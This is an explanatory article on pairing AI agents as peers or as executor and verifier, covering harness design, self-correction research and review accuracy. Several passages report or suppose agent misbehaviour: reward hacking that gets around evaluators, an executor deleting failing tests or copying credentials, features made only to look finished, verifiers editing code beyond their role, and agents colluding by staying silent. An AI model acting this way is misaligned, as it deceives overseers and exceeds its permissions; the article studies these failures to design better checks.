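# Two AI agents checking each other: equal peers, or one that works and one that verifies

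## Two agents on one task: the possible arrangements

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal in steps, such as reading files, editing them and running code. Two agents can share a task in two basic ways. They can work as equals and check each other, or one can do the work while the other checks it. Developers use both arrangements, often for writing software, because a single agent makes mistakes and is poor at catching them when it judges its own work. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had agents grade what they had just built, the agents tended to praise it even where a person could see that it was mediocre. A second agent may judge the work better, but it takes more money and time, and it can object to good work or agree with bad work.

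### Agent, context and harness

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. An earlier guide by Anthropic separates agents from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. A pair of agents can combine the two if each agent chooses its own steps while fixed code controls whose turn it is.

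An agent's context is everything the model is given as input when it produces the next piece of text: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of its tools. Context space is limited, and models recall details less reliably as it fills. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their context and the software around them, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out, and they tend to act alike when those match too.

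That surrounding software is the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) divides it into four parts: the loop, the tool interface, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness determines when validation runs and when execution may stop. With two agents, the harness also implements the arrangement between them. It passes one agent's files to the other or withholds them, and it accepts or rejects finished work. The harness sets permissions too, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives as examples the commands that need a person's approval and the directories that an agent may write to. A checking agent might edit the code even if its prompt tells it not to, but it can't if the harness gives it no write access.

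### Doing, verifying and monitoring

Suppose two agents must add a feature to a web application so that users can reset a forgotten password through a link in an email. The application's code is in a repository, a shared store of its files and of every change to them.

Doing the work means writing the code for the link, the email and the new page. Verification means checking whether the result is correct, such as whether the link works, expires, and fails on a second use. Monitoring means checking whether the agent's actions stay within its task and permissions, for example whether it opened the file with the live mail server's credentials or deleted a test that kept failing. An agent can pass one check and fail the other. It might write a correct reset page but copy the credentials, or stay within its task and permissions but produce a link that never expires. A verifier needs the artifact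 (here the code) and a statement of what the code should do, while a monitor needs a record of the agent's actions. The session log in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* is one such record, and it keeps every event of a run outside the agent's context.

Some conduct falls under both. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deals with code that passes an automatic evaluator by getting around it instead of solving the problem. The result is wrong and the conduct is out of bounds, but the test report looks fine.

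### Where the designs come from

The direct ancestors of these arrangements date from 2023. Madaan and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own output, other researchers had several copies of a model debate an answer, and Huang and colleagues built AgentCoder, which used separate agents to write code, design tests and run them. *Adversarial Review* (2026) lists AgentCoder among the systems with separate coding roles. Two older precedents, code review and the airline cockpit, come from human work. In code review, a second developer reads a change before it joins the shared code, traditionally to provide an independent check on the author. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this rationale fails once an agent is the author, because people approve long, plausible code with little scrutiny if it passes its tests, and it proposes an independent agent as the reviewer. In the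 cockpit, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The second pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying", until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003) adopted "pilot monitoring" as the better name because crew studies and accident data had shown how much depends on that pilot's watching. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, names Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as the clearest cases of crews whose monitoring failed.

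### The same feature under six arrangements

Symmetric peers are two agents with the same task, information and authority, each both working and checking. In asymmetric roles, the agents differ in task, information, authority or reward. The usual form has an executor, which does the work, and a verifier, which checks it and does not produce it. In mutual monitoring each agent watches the other and can object or report. For the password feature, typical versions look like this:

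| Arrangement | Who writes | Who reads | Who may stop the work | Who decides that it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric peers | Both | Each reads the other's changes | Either, by withholding approval | Both together |
| Executor and adviser | Executor | Adviser reads the change | Executor only | Executor |
| Executor and verifier with a veto | Executor | Verifier reads the change and may run it | Verifier, by rejecting it | Verifier |
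| Executor and monitor | Executor | Monitor reads the log of actions | Monitor, by halting the run | Executor, once the tests pass |
| Executor and verifier who monitor each other | Executor | Verifier reads the change, executor reads the verdict | Either, by objecting | Verifier, or a person if the executor contests the verdict |
| Alternating roles | One agent at a time | The other agent | The reading agent, by taking over | The agent that did not write the last change |

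The peers might each write half of the feature, or each write all of it and compare versions. Debate protocols, in which the agents argue over several rounds, are one way to organise the comparison. In practice, agents are rarely pure equals, at least when a decision is made. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and had them search 15 open-source projects for security holes and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then made the final ruling on every finding. A pair needs an arbiter even more than a large group does, because a vote can't settle a disagreement between two agents.

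An adviser leaves the executor in charge. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a model from a second provider reviews a coding agent's completed turn but may not change anything. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, set up by hand. The makers of a public software catalogue built new features with one agent, Claude Code, then had it call another, Codex, in a fresh context to look for ways the program could fail. Codex had to give a concrete failure scenario and a proposed correction with each finding. A second review, after the fixes, found further problems.

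A verifier with a veto decides whether the work is accepted. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their company's data-analysis system, in which the agents that write code cannot declare it complete, even when it passes the automated tests. Only a critic can approve it. That system has more than 50 agents, but the rule needs only two. Anthropic used the same rule in a harness for building whole applications, where an evaluator clicked through the running program and failed the work if any score fell below a fixed threshold. Before any coding began, though, the executor proposed what it would build and how to test it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two negotiated until they agreed on the standard the evaluator would later apply.

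### Four dimensions of asymmetry

"Different roles" is a loose description because agents can differ in four respects, each of which can vary independently.

The most visible difference between two agents is their task. One agent writes the reset page and the other writes tests for it, while both see the same files, hold the same permissions and succeed or fail together. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, paired a coder agent with a tester agent on engineering calculations. The pair scored highest of the configurations they tested, though they call the experiment exploratory. The two agents differed at least in task, but a designer who copies the pair still has to decide what the tester sees and whether it can reject the code.

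Information can differ between agents that are otherwise equal. In one experiment, Anthropic gave four agents one vote each on the same choice, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts among them so that no agent had them all. In the repository, one agent might have the customers' complaints about the old login page while its peer has only the code. Giving a reviewer a fresh context also deliberately creates a difference in information, because the reviewer reads the code without the executor's reasons for it.

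Authority covers what the harness lets each agent do. The adviser and the verifier with a veto may read the same change, follow the same instructions and write the same criticism, but only the verifier can block the change. Whether anything outside the agents enforces the protocol is a further choice. *Adversarial Review* tests its reviewer and critic both with a program controlling the protocol and with an agent that has the protocol only as text, with no outside enforcement.

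Reward is what counts as success for each agent, whether set by training, a score or its instructions. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe agents with common goals but opposing incentives. Their executor pushes for something workable, while their critic pushes for correctness. Two password agents with equal powers could still have different rewards if one earned credit for a merged feature and the other for every real fault it found.

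A designer can set each dimension separately, but the effect of one depends on the others. A veto is of little use to a verifier that cannot see the fault. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) makes this point about pilots, who cannot intervene in a problem they have not recognised. A review is also of little use if half the change never reached the reviewer. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* therefore requires proof that the reviewer received the complete material and returned a usable answer, because the reviewing program can run to its end without either happening.

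### Watching in both directions

Pilots in a cockpit monitor each other even though their roles are unequal. At any moment, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot calls out deviations, such as the aircraft being slightly too high on its approach, and the flying pilot answers and corrects them. If the flying pilot doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the airline's procedures may have the monitoring pilot take control. The flying pilot also corrects the monitoring pilot. In some operations, the monitoring pilot enters the settings for the flight guidance system, and when an entry is wrong, the flying pilot points it out and asks for the right one.

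In a cockpit, task and rank are separate. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists the duties of the flying and monitoring pilots alongside those of the captain and first officer. It makes the whole crew responsible for the flightpath, although only one pilot controls it at a time. The pilots can swap tasks mid-flight, and the FAA wants them to do so aloud, with an offer, an acceptance and a short summary of the aircraft's state, so that everyone knows who is flying.

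In the repository, the verifier might reject the password feature, claiming that the link never expires. The executor has a test showing that the link fails after 30 minutes, so it contests the verdict. It could also report that the verifier approved an earlier change without running it. The executor can do both without equal authority, provided it has a way to raise objections and a person or a fixed rule settles them. Otherwise, the verifier would be ruling on complaints about itself.

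The analogy with pilots fails when the checker takes over the work. Each pilot must be fully able to fly the aircraft, and a monitoring pilot who takes control has rescued the flight. But a verifier that rewrites the reset page is now the author of the code it was meant to check, so the page needs another reviewer. Alternating roles solves this only if the first agent then reviews the rewrite.

### What decides between the arrangements

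The choice turns on four questions of fact, and the answers can differ from one task to the next.

1. **Is checking easier than doing?** Trying an expired link takes less skill than writing the feature, whereas judging whether the design will still be sound in two years may take more. What matters is the verifier's detection rate, the share of wrong work that it flags, together with its false-alarm rate, the share of correct work that it flags. If checking is no easier than doing, a second attempt at the feature may be worth more than a review of the first.
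2. **Do disagreements end well?** Two peers can reach a stalemate, an exchange that ends without a decision or does not end. They can also slide into false agreement, where one gives way without evidence. Where either is common, there is a case for giving one agent, or somebody outside the pair, the last word.
3. **Do the two err together?** If each agent misses one fault in ten, and independently, both miss one in a hundred. If they have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that both tend to miss, the figure can be as bad as one in ten, and new job titles for the same two models may not improve it.
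4. **Will each report the other?** A channel for objections is useless if an agent stays silent when its partner cuts a corner. Economists have long studied the human version, in which an employer pays one agent to watch another and the two may do better by colluding. If the agents do stay silent, the monitoring has to come from the harness or from a person.

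## Why separate the agent that checks from the agent that does

A separate verifier costs extra, and it is often the same model as the executor with a different prompt. Developers still use one for three reasons: checking is easier than doing, a model judges its own work poorly, and making a separate checker sceptical is easier than making an executor self-critical. Experiments support all three, but not for every task.

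### When checking is easier than doing

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones. If nine answers in ten are correct, a verifier that approves everything is right 90% of the time without checking anything. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score earned by approving everything and counts only the rest as verification.

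Code with runnable tests is much easier to check than to write. To write the password-reset feature, the executor has to find a working program among countless broken ones. The verifier can check that the link expires after 30 minutes by requesting one, moving the clock forward 31 minutes and clicking it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the work of searching for a solution. Anyone with a reliable check could produce a solution by trying candidates until one passed, but there may be too many to try. Computer scientists have not settled whether some clever method can always avoid that search, a question known as P versus NP.

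The harness can run tests without a second agent. A verifier is useful for faults that no test covers. A September 2026 post by the software company Quilt gives the example of code that passes its tests but doesn't do what was intended. For these faults, the difference in difficulty between doing the work and checking it is smaller, because the verifier first has to work out what might have gone wrong.

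Advanced mathematics has no test to run either. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. The models consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. This shows only that they caught some real errors, because a verifier that approved every step would score exactly the share that was right.

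Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen when many answers are acceptable. Its example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. It is easy to produce a pair that is not isomorphic by giving one graph an extra line, but there is no known fast method for checking whether any given pair is isomorphic. (The paper calls this problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that.) Similarly, in software design, an executor can pick a simple login scheme that is plainly safe, while the verifier has to judge whatever scheme it receives, including an elaborate one with a subtle security hole.

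A long factual report is another hard case for the verifier, because it has to check every claim, while the writer can leave out any it is unsure of. How well the verifier can check claims from memory depends on how much its training data covered the subject. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it recalled half of them. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The model was therefore much better at checking facts it had partly learned than at recalling them. It could recall heavily covered facts, such as recent stock-index prices, as well as it could check them.

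Facts that change are even harder to check from memory. When Davidson and colleagues trained smaller models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both. A verifier relying on memory could therefore pass a report with last year's figure. Looking the figure up would help, though Davidson and colleagues did not test that.

Errors of reasoning in a long text are also easy to miss. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models research manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. When asked for an ordinary review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors, and neither caught any of the trends that were stated backwards. Both are older models, and current ones may do better.

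The size of the gap in open-ended design is disputed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that the gap is larger in creative work than elsewhere, because a creative product has to be both good and new, and such a product is easier to recognise than to make. The argument is informal, and the paper concedes that the check judges quality only approximately. In Anthropic's experiments with web design, the evaluator's scores generally rose from round to round, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Because there is no agreed right answer, it is hard to tell how often the verifier was wrong.

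### How a model treats its own mistakes

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of those gains to experiments that had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The researchers had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, two rounds of review lowered its accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

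Those models are long out of date, and the experiment doesn't show why they failed. They might have been unable to recognise the error at all, or unable to recognise it only in their own work. Later experiments distinguish these explanations by keeping the error the same and changing only who appears to have made it.

The input to a chat model consists of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in one or the other. A model corrected the answer 3 to 1 + 1 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own turn. Across 14 open models with no special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that the models reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most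 of the difference, so the models were able to correct it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data, which contained hardly any examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway.

Errors planted by a researcher differ from errors a model makes itself. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These low rates are more relevant to two agents running on the same model than the results for planted errors.

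Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. In other runs they also repeated the claim verbatim, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory entry. With the best of these labels, the share of runs in which the model called the claim wrong rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim on its own, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

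The models' final answers hardly improved, because they had often worked out the right value anyway without mentioning the wrong one. The new label therefore does little for a model working alone. It matters more in a pair, because the executor can fix only the faults the verifier names, and the harness can block only what the verifier rejects. The advantage is also easy to lose. One model adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3% of runs, but in 70% when instructed in a single sentence to treat the memory as true. Prompting the verifier to trust the executor's summary could have the same effect.

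The result extends from planted claims to whole pieces of work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one. For code, they measured the chance that a piece that passed its tests got a higher rating than one that failed, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The chance was 0.99 when a model rated its own code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was asked for the rating afterward in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Models gave higher ratings in the same conversation, and most of the increase went to bad code.

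The model's ratings depended on where the code appeared in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, as did giving it more room to reason. Khullar and colleagues therefore recommend moving the work into a new context before having it rated, which doesn't require a second model.

Checking in a fresh context still misses some errors, because a model finds its own errors plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well a model distinguished wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where zero means not at all. The model scored 1.78 on its own wrong answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 5.08 on answers to a different question. It did worse the more plausible the answers were, so authorship alone does not explain the low score on its own errors. Plausibility would also explain why Tsui's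 models caught so few of their real errors under another label. A second copy of the model will tend to find the same errors plausible, so separating the agents does little to catch them.

### Making the checker sceptical

A separate verifier has its own prompt, which a developer can make as strict as the task requires. The alternative is to tell the executor to doubt itself, which Chen and colleagues tried on one model. When simply asked to audit its reasoning, the model named the planted error in 16.7% of runs. Warning it that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%, and the best of three such prompts reached only 23.3%. When they relabelled the claim containing the error as a memory, the rate was 70%.

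Prompts do change how a separate reviewer behaves. In the experiment with research manuscripts, asking the two models to verify the content raised the share of errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%, though they still missed more than three quarters.

Pressing a verifier to find faults can also make it report false ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which GPT-4o reported one language error when the prompt didn't suggest a number. When the prompt suggested six, it reported exactly six, adding trivial faults and things that were not errors, such as the spacing around punctuation. This is a single case, but it shows why developers should measure false alarms as well as detections, and why demanding a fixed number of problems is a poor way to make a verifier strict.

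### What one review does to accuracy

Whether a review improves the work depends on how good the work was before the review. Let *p* be the share of the executor's work that is correct, *d* the verifier's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The executor revises everything the verifier flags. A revision repairs wrong work with probability *r* and breaks correct work with probability *b*.

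Correct work suffers only if the verifier flags it and the revision then breaks it, which happens to a share *fb*. So *p*(1 − *fb*) of all the work is correct and stays correct. Wrong work becomes correct only if the verifier flags it and the revision repairs it, which adds (1 − *p*)*dr*. Accuracy after one review is the sum:

*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier flags half of the wrong work (*d* = 0.5) and a fifth of the correct work (*f* = 0.2), and that revision repairs 40% of the flagged wrong work (*r* = 0.4) and breaks 10% of the flagged correct work (*b* = 0.1). If 77% of the executor's work is correct before review, the share afterward is 0.77 × 0.98 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 80%, a gain of 3 points. If 95% is correct before review, the share afterward is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 94%, a loss of 1 point. The same verifier lowers the better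 executor's accuracy because there is less wrong work to repair and more correct work to break.

Gains and losses balance when *p* equals *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*), which is about 91% here. If the four rates stayed the same, each further round of review would move accuracy closer to 91%, from below or above, without passing it. In practice *d* would probably fall after the first round, because the remaining faults are the ones the verifier has already missed.

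The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for that verifier and two variants. One variant raises half as many false alarms. The other catches more faults but raises twice as many false alarms.

| Executor's accuracy before review | Original verifier (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2) | Fewer false alarms (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1) | More suspicious (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +6.8 | +7.4 | +10.4 |
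| 77% | +3.1 | +3.8 | +4.3 |
| 95% | −0.9 | about 0 | −2.2 |

The suspicious verifier is the best of the three for a weak executor and the worst for a strong one. A developer who tunes a verifier to be strict with an error-prone executor may have to retune it when a better model replaces that executor.

The results of Huang and colleagues fit this pattern. When they used the correct answers to decide what needed revision, there were no false alarms, so accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points, which means it corrected about 35% of its wrong answers. When GPT-4 had to judge its own answers, its accuracy fell 4 points in the first round, from 95.5%. It must have changed at least 4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and it could have gained at most 4.5 points by correcting all its errors.

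An agent often fails to fix an error even after being told about it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models which of their answers to a multiple-choice test were wrong and let them try again. Two of the models corrected about 17% of those answers and a third corrected 37%, while choosing at random among the remaining options would have corrected 33%. Even a perfect verifier would have done little for the first two models if it only told them an answer was wrong. The executor may fix more errors if the verifier describes the fault and how to reproduce it.

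The formula leaves out the resources a review takes and treats every error as equally bad. Quilt advises developers to reserve review for consequential work, such as deletions and other hard-to-reverse steps, or security changes that a person can't judge at a glance. This advice is based on experience, not measurement. It would have developers review the password feature but skip review for a one-line fix with a passing test. When a missed fault would do serious harm, a review can be worth having even if it slightly lowers the share of work that is correct.

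### Anthropic's generator and evaluator harness

Anthropic's harness for building whole applications, described in March 2026, is based on all three arguments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) names the engineer as Prithvi Rajasekaran. His executor is called the "generator" and his verifier the "evaluator". A third agent, the planner, runs before them and turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.

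In the first version, the executor worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the two agents negotiated a contract that set the standard for the work, writing files for each other to read. The contract for a single screen of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The verifier operated the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and tested the database as well as the interface. If the work failed, the executor received a detailed account of what was wrong.

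Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game he could play, with some flaws, such as a wall too high to jump over. Its verifier found several faults, including an error in how the server routed requests that had got past the automated tests. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), an account of a talk by two of his colleagues, reports that the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, so the single agent must have cost less than $10.

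The verifier was poor at this at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they did not matter and approved the work. In the formula, those faults count as missed. It also tended to test the obvious paths and skip the unusual ones. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, and he needed several rounds of this before he found its grading reasonable. Even then, it missed bugs in features deep inside the application.

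This evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few builds, not a controlled trial. Besides a verifier, the harness that built the game had a planner, which wrote a specification of 16 features, and a much larger budget than the single agent. Rajasekaran does not report giving a single agent the same specification and budget, so the comparison can't show how much the verifier contributed. In his design experiments, the first draft was better than one made without any special prompt, even before the verifier had given feedback. He suspects that the written criteria, which both agents received, accounted for part of the improvement. *Adversarial Review* also found that a single reviewer added nothing on one coding benchmark.

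When Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed parts of the harness one at a time to find out which still mattered. He dropped the sprints, because the new model could work through a long build without them, and had the verifier review the application at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. With Opus 4.5, his builds had been at the limit of what the executor could do alone, and the verifier had caught important faults throughout. The executor could easily do many of the same tasks with Opus 4.6, and for those he found the verifier an unnecessary expense, though it still helped with the parts that the executor could not do reliably. This agrees with the formula, in which a review has less to gain as *p* rises.

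He tried the simpler harness on a program for composing and recording music in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the executor worked coherently for more than two of those hours. In its first review, the verifier praised the design but found that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The specification called for all of these features, but the executor had only made them look finished. Because Claude cannot hear, the verifier could operate the program but could not judge the music it produced, which the people who listened to it thought was poor.

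## What the verifier sees and what it may stop

A verifier can judge only what the harness gives it, and its objection stops the work only if the harness allows it to.

### From the finished artifact to the executor's whole context

A developer can choose among four settings, each of which adds something to the one above it.

| The verifier gets | In the password feature | What this adds | Drawback |
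|---|---|---|---|
| The artifact only | The code | A reading free of the executor's account | The verifier must infer whether the code works |
| Artifact and evidence | Also test results and a running copy | Claims that it can check against results | The executor may have chosen the evidence |
| The record of actions | Also every file opened and command run | Steps that left no mark on the code | Long and costly to read |
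| The executor's whole context | Also the executor's instructions and reasoning | The reason for each choice | The verifier may adopt the executor's assumptions |

More context gives the verifier more evidence, but much of that evidence comes from the executor. A verifier that reads only the reset page may test whether old links still work, but one that has also read the executor's remark that the server deletes old links may skip the test.

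Giving the verifier evidence beyond the artifact can make only a small difference. *FactReview* (2026) describes an agent that checks the claims in research papers, partly by running the papers' code. On 28 papers with code, switching off these runs raised the agent's rate of false support (accepting a claim it should not) from 6.5% to 8.0%. Without the runs, the agent could still consult the code and the related literature. Many runs also yielded nothing, as only 36 of 56 planned tasks were valid after three rounds of repair.

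The record of actions can matter more. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 100 jobs that an agent had done as a personal assistant, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had judged the work against 2,586 criteria and found that the agent failed about 30% of them. Each verifier's F1 score combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its objections that were right, and a perfect score is 1. A verifier that read only the agent's final message scored 0.65. Two that could also inspect the final state of the files and accounts scored 0.92. The researchers' own system, Sauron, could also inspect the record of actions, and scored 0.96.

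These systems differed in more than access, and a fifth verifier that could inspect both the state and the record scored just 0.52. In a cleaner test, where the only change was to remove Sauron's access to the record, its score fell by 0.15 on a set of 860 criteria that included planted faults. Many of those faults were visible only in the record, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

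Sauron searches the record for relevant entries instead of reading it from start to finish, and a separate check compares each claim Sauron makes with the entry it cites. Giving Sauron the full record as input raised its score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. A verifier therefore needs to be able to search the record but doesn't need all of it in its context.

The record can also mislead the verifier. In a test in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and report the fifth. It ranked them incorrectly, but the verifier passed the work because the reported document matched the ranking in the agent's own record. A stronger model in the verifier's role asserted only that the record contained this ranking, and it did not pass the work.

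It is less clear how the executor's reasoning affects a separate verifier. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate code more leniently in the conversation that produced it, but in that study the rater had also written the code. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with and without a shared conversation history, keeping the agents' permissions separate in both cases, but the results were inconclusive.

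### One claim at a time

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), the developer Apodex's report on its own product, describes a lead agent that divides a task among other agents and calls in verifiers. Apodex believes that a verifier that inherits the full record, including the executor's reasoning, easily becomes anchored to the assumptions in it, but the report offers no measurement of this. Apodex also does not want the verifier to solve the whole problem again from scratch, because a second attempt can contain as many errors as the first.

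Its verifiers instead receive one claim, the evidence for it, and the relevant requirement. They try to refute the claim by looking for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking names, dates, figures and formulas. In the password feature, the claim might be that each link works only once, and the evidence might be a test log. The verifier would look for a way to use a link twice, perhaps by opening it in two browser windows at once. If it succeeds, the lead agent knows which claim failed and why, and can reopen only that piece of work.

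Apodex compares the whole team with a single agent using the same model. The team scored 54.3 to the single agent's 48.7 on a test of investment research, 63.3 to 55.0 on research-level science problems, and 38.5 to 34.4 on long professional tasks. But the team also used more agents and more computation, so the scores do not show what the verifiers contributed. Apodex also used its own judging system to grade the working process. The grade for final verification rose by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2 between versions 1.0 and 1.1. However, the model had also changed, and Apodex acknowledges that these grades do not isolate any one component's effect.

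A verifier assigned only to refute the executor's claims will miss any requirement the executor made no claim about, such as a limit on how many reset emails one person can request.

### A fixed program computes the verdict

Sun and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, address that gap by deriving the requirements separately from the executor's account. One model role reads the task, the record and the final answer, and lists the executor's claims before any check is run. Another gets only the task and a description of the files as they were before the work began, and writes the conditions that the result must meet. Because this role is never shown the work, the executor cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass". Other roles challenge the conditions, propose a check for each, run the checks, and review the findings. All six roles run on the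 same model, but they share no conversation and pass each other only structured data.

None of these roles decides whether the work passes. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to what they found:

- If conclusive evidence refutes a required condition, the work fails.
- If a check crashes, or its review fails, the work remains unverified.
- If all the evidence comes from the executor's record and none from the delivered files, the work remains unverified even when every condition appears to hold.

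These rules prevent a verifier from finding a fault and then excusing it, as Anthropic's evaluator did. But models still supply the program's inputs, so a badly chosen condition or check can produce a wrong verdict.

In the main test, the system was given five finished attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark and had to pick a successful one. On 53 tasks the choice didn't matter, because all five attempts had succeeded or all had failed. On the other 36, the system picked a success 30 times. A verifier that used the same model to score the attempts from the record alone did so 24 times. The scoring may favour the new system, however, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and ties are more likely with the new system's few levels of verdict than with the verifier's fine-grained scores.

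Sun and colleagues also had the system check an agent's claims while the agent was still working, and return any counterexamples. The agent then solved more tasks on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash vulnerable software) | 50 | 37 | 45 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |

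Verification made the work take about ten times as long, and the researchers ran each task only once per condition. They left to future work both comparisons using equal amounts of computation and ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time. The results therefore support the system as a whole but don't show how much the separate roles or the fixed rules contributed. The researchers also tried a stronger model on a few tasks. It made fewer mistakes in finding and using evidence, but it still sometimes used the executor's own files as the standard and still read some requirements too literally.

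### Advice, veto, editing and halting

Besides advising or vetoing, a verifier may be allowed to edit the work, and a monitor may be allowed to halt the executor during a run. Halting matters most when an action does immediate damage. If the executor deletes the customer table overnight, rejecting its password feature in the morning will not restore it.

Letting the verifier edit saves a round of messages, but its edits then need another reviewer. A role description in a prompt is a weak safeguard against unwanted edits. Kim and colleagues tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier, with roles assigned either by prompt alone or through the operating system's permissions. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with permissions. Success rates did not differ measurably between the two setups, so a developer who looked only at those would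 not notice that the verifier was doing the executor's job.

In the data-analysis system of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, a planner writes the steps and the acceptance criteria, and the user approves the plan before work begins. Other agents write and run the code. When a critic vetoes the result, for example because a total is wrong, the same agents try again under the same plan. If the critics keep rejecting the work, or their objections contradict each other, the user decides what to do. A policy breach goes to the user immediately, and work stops until the user gives explicit approval.

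One company recorded 522 sessions of financial analysis by its customers. Critics passed the first attempt in 130 sessions. In another 344, the work was approved after critics of code or charts objected, and in 7 it was approved after objections from a final critic that judged the output as a whole. Users rejected the work in the remaining 41 sessions, or 7.9%. In the 392 sessions that needed retries, the retries took 38.6% of the credits charged. The 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts accounted for 68% of the credits charged for retries.

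Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe this as a fall in the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, which overstates the evidence. The 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic objected, rightly or not. The 7.9% is the share in which a user objected, so errors that no user noticed count as successes. The researchers could not measure how often critics rejected good work, and suggest that retries correct such mistakes because the work moves towards approval. But a critic can approve wrong work, and each needless revision may break something that was right.

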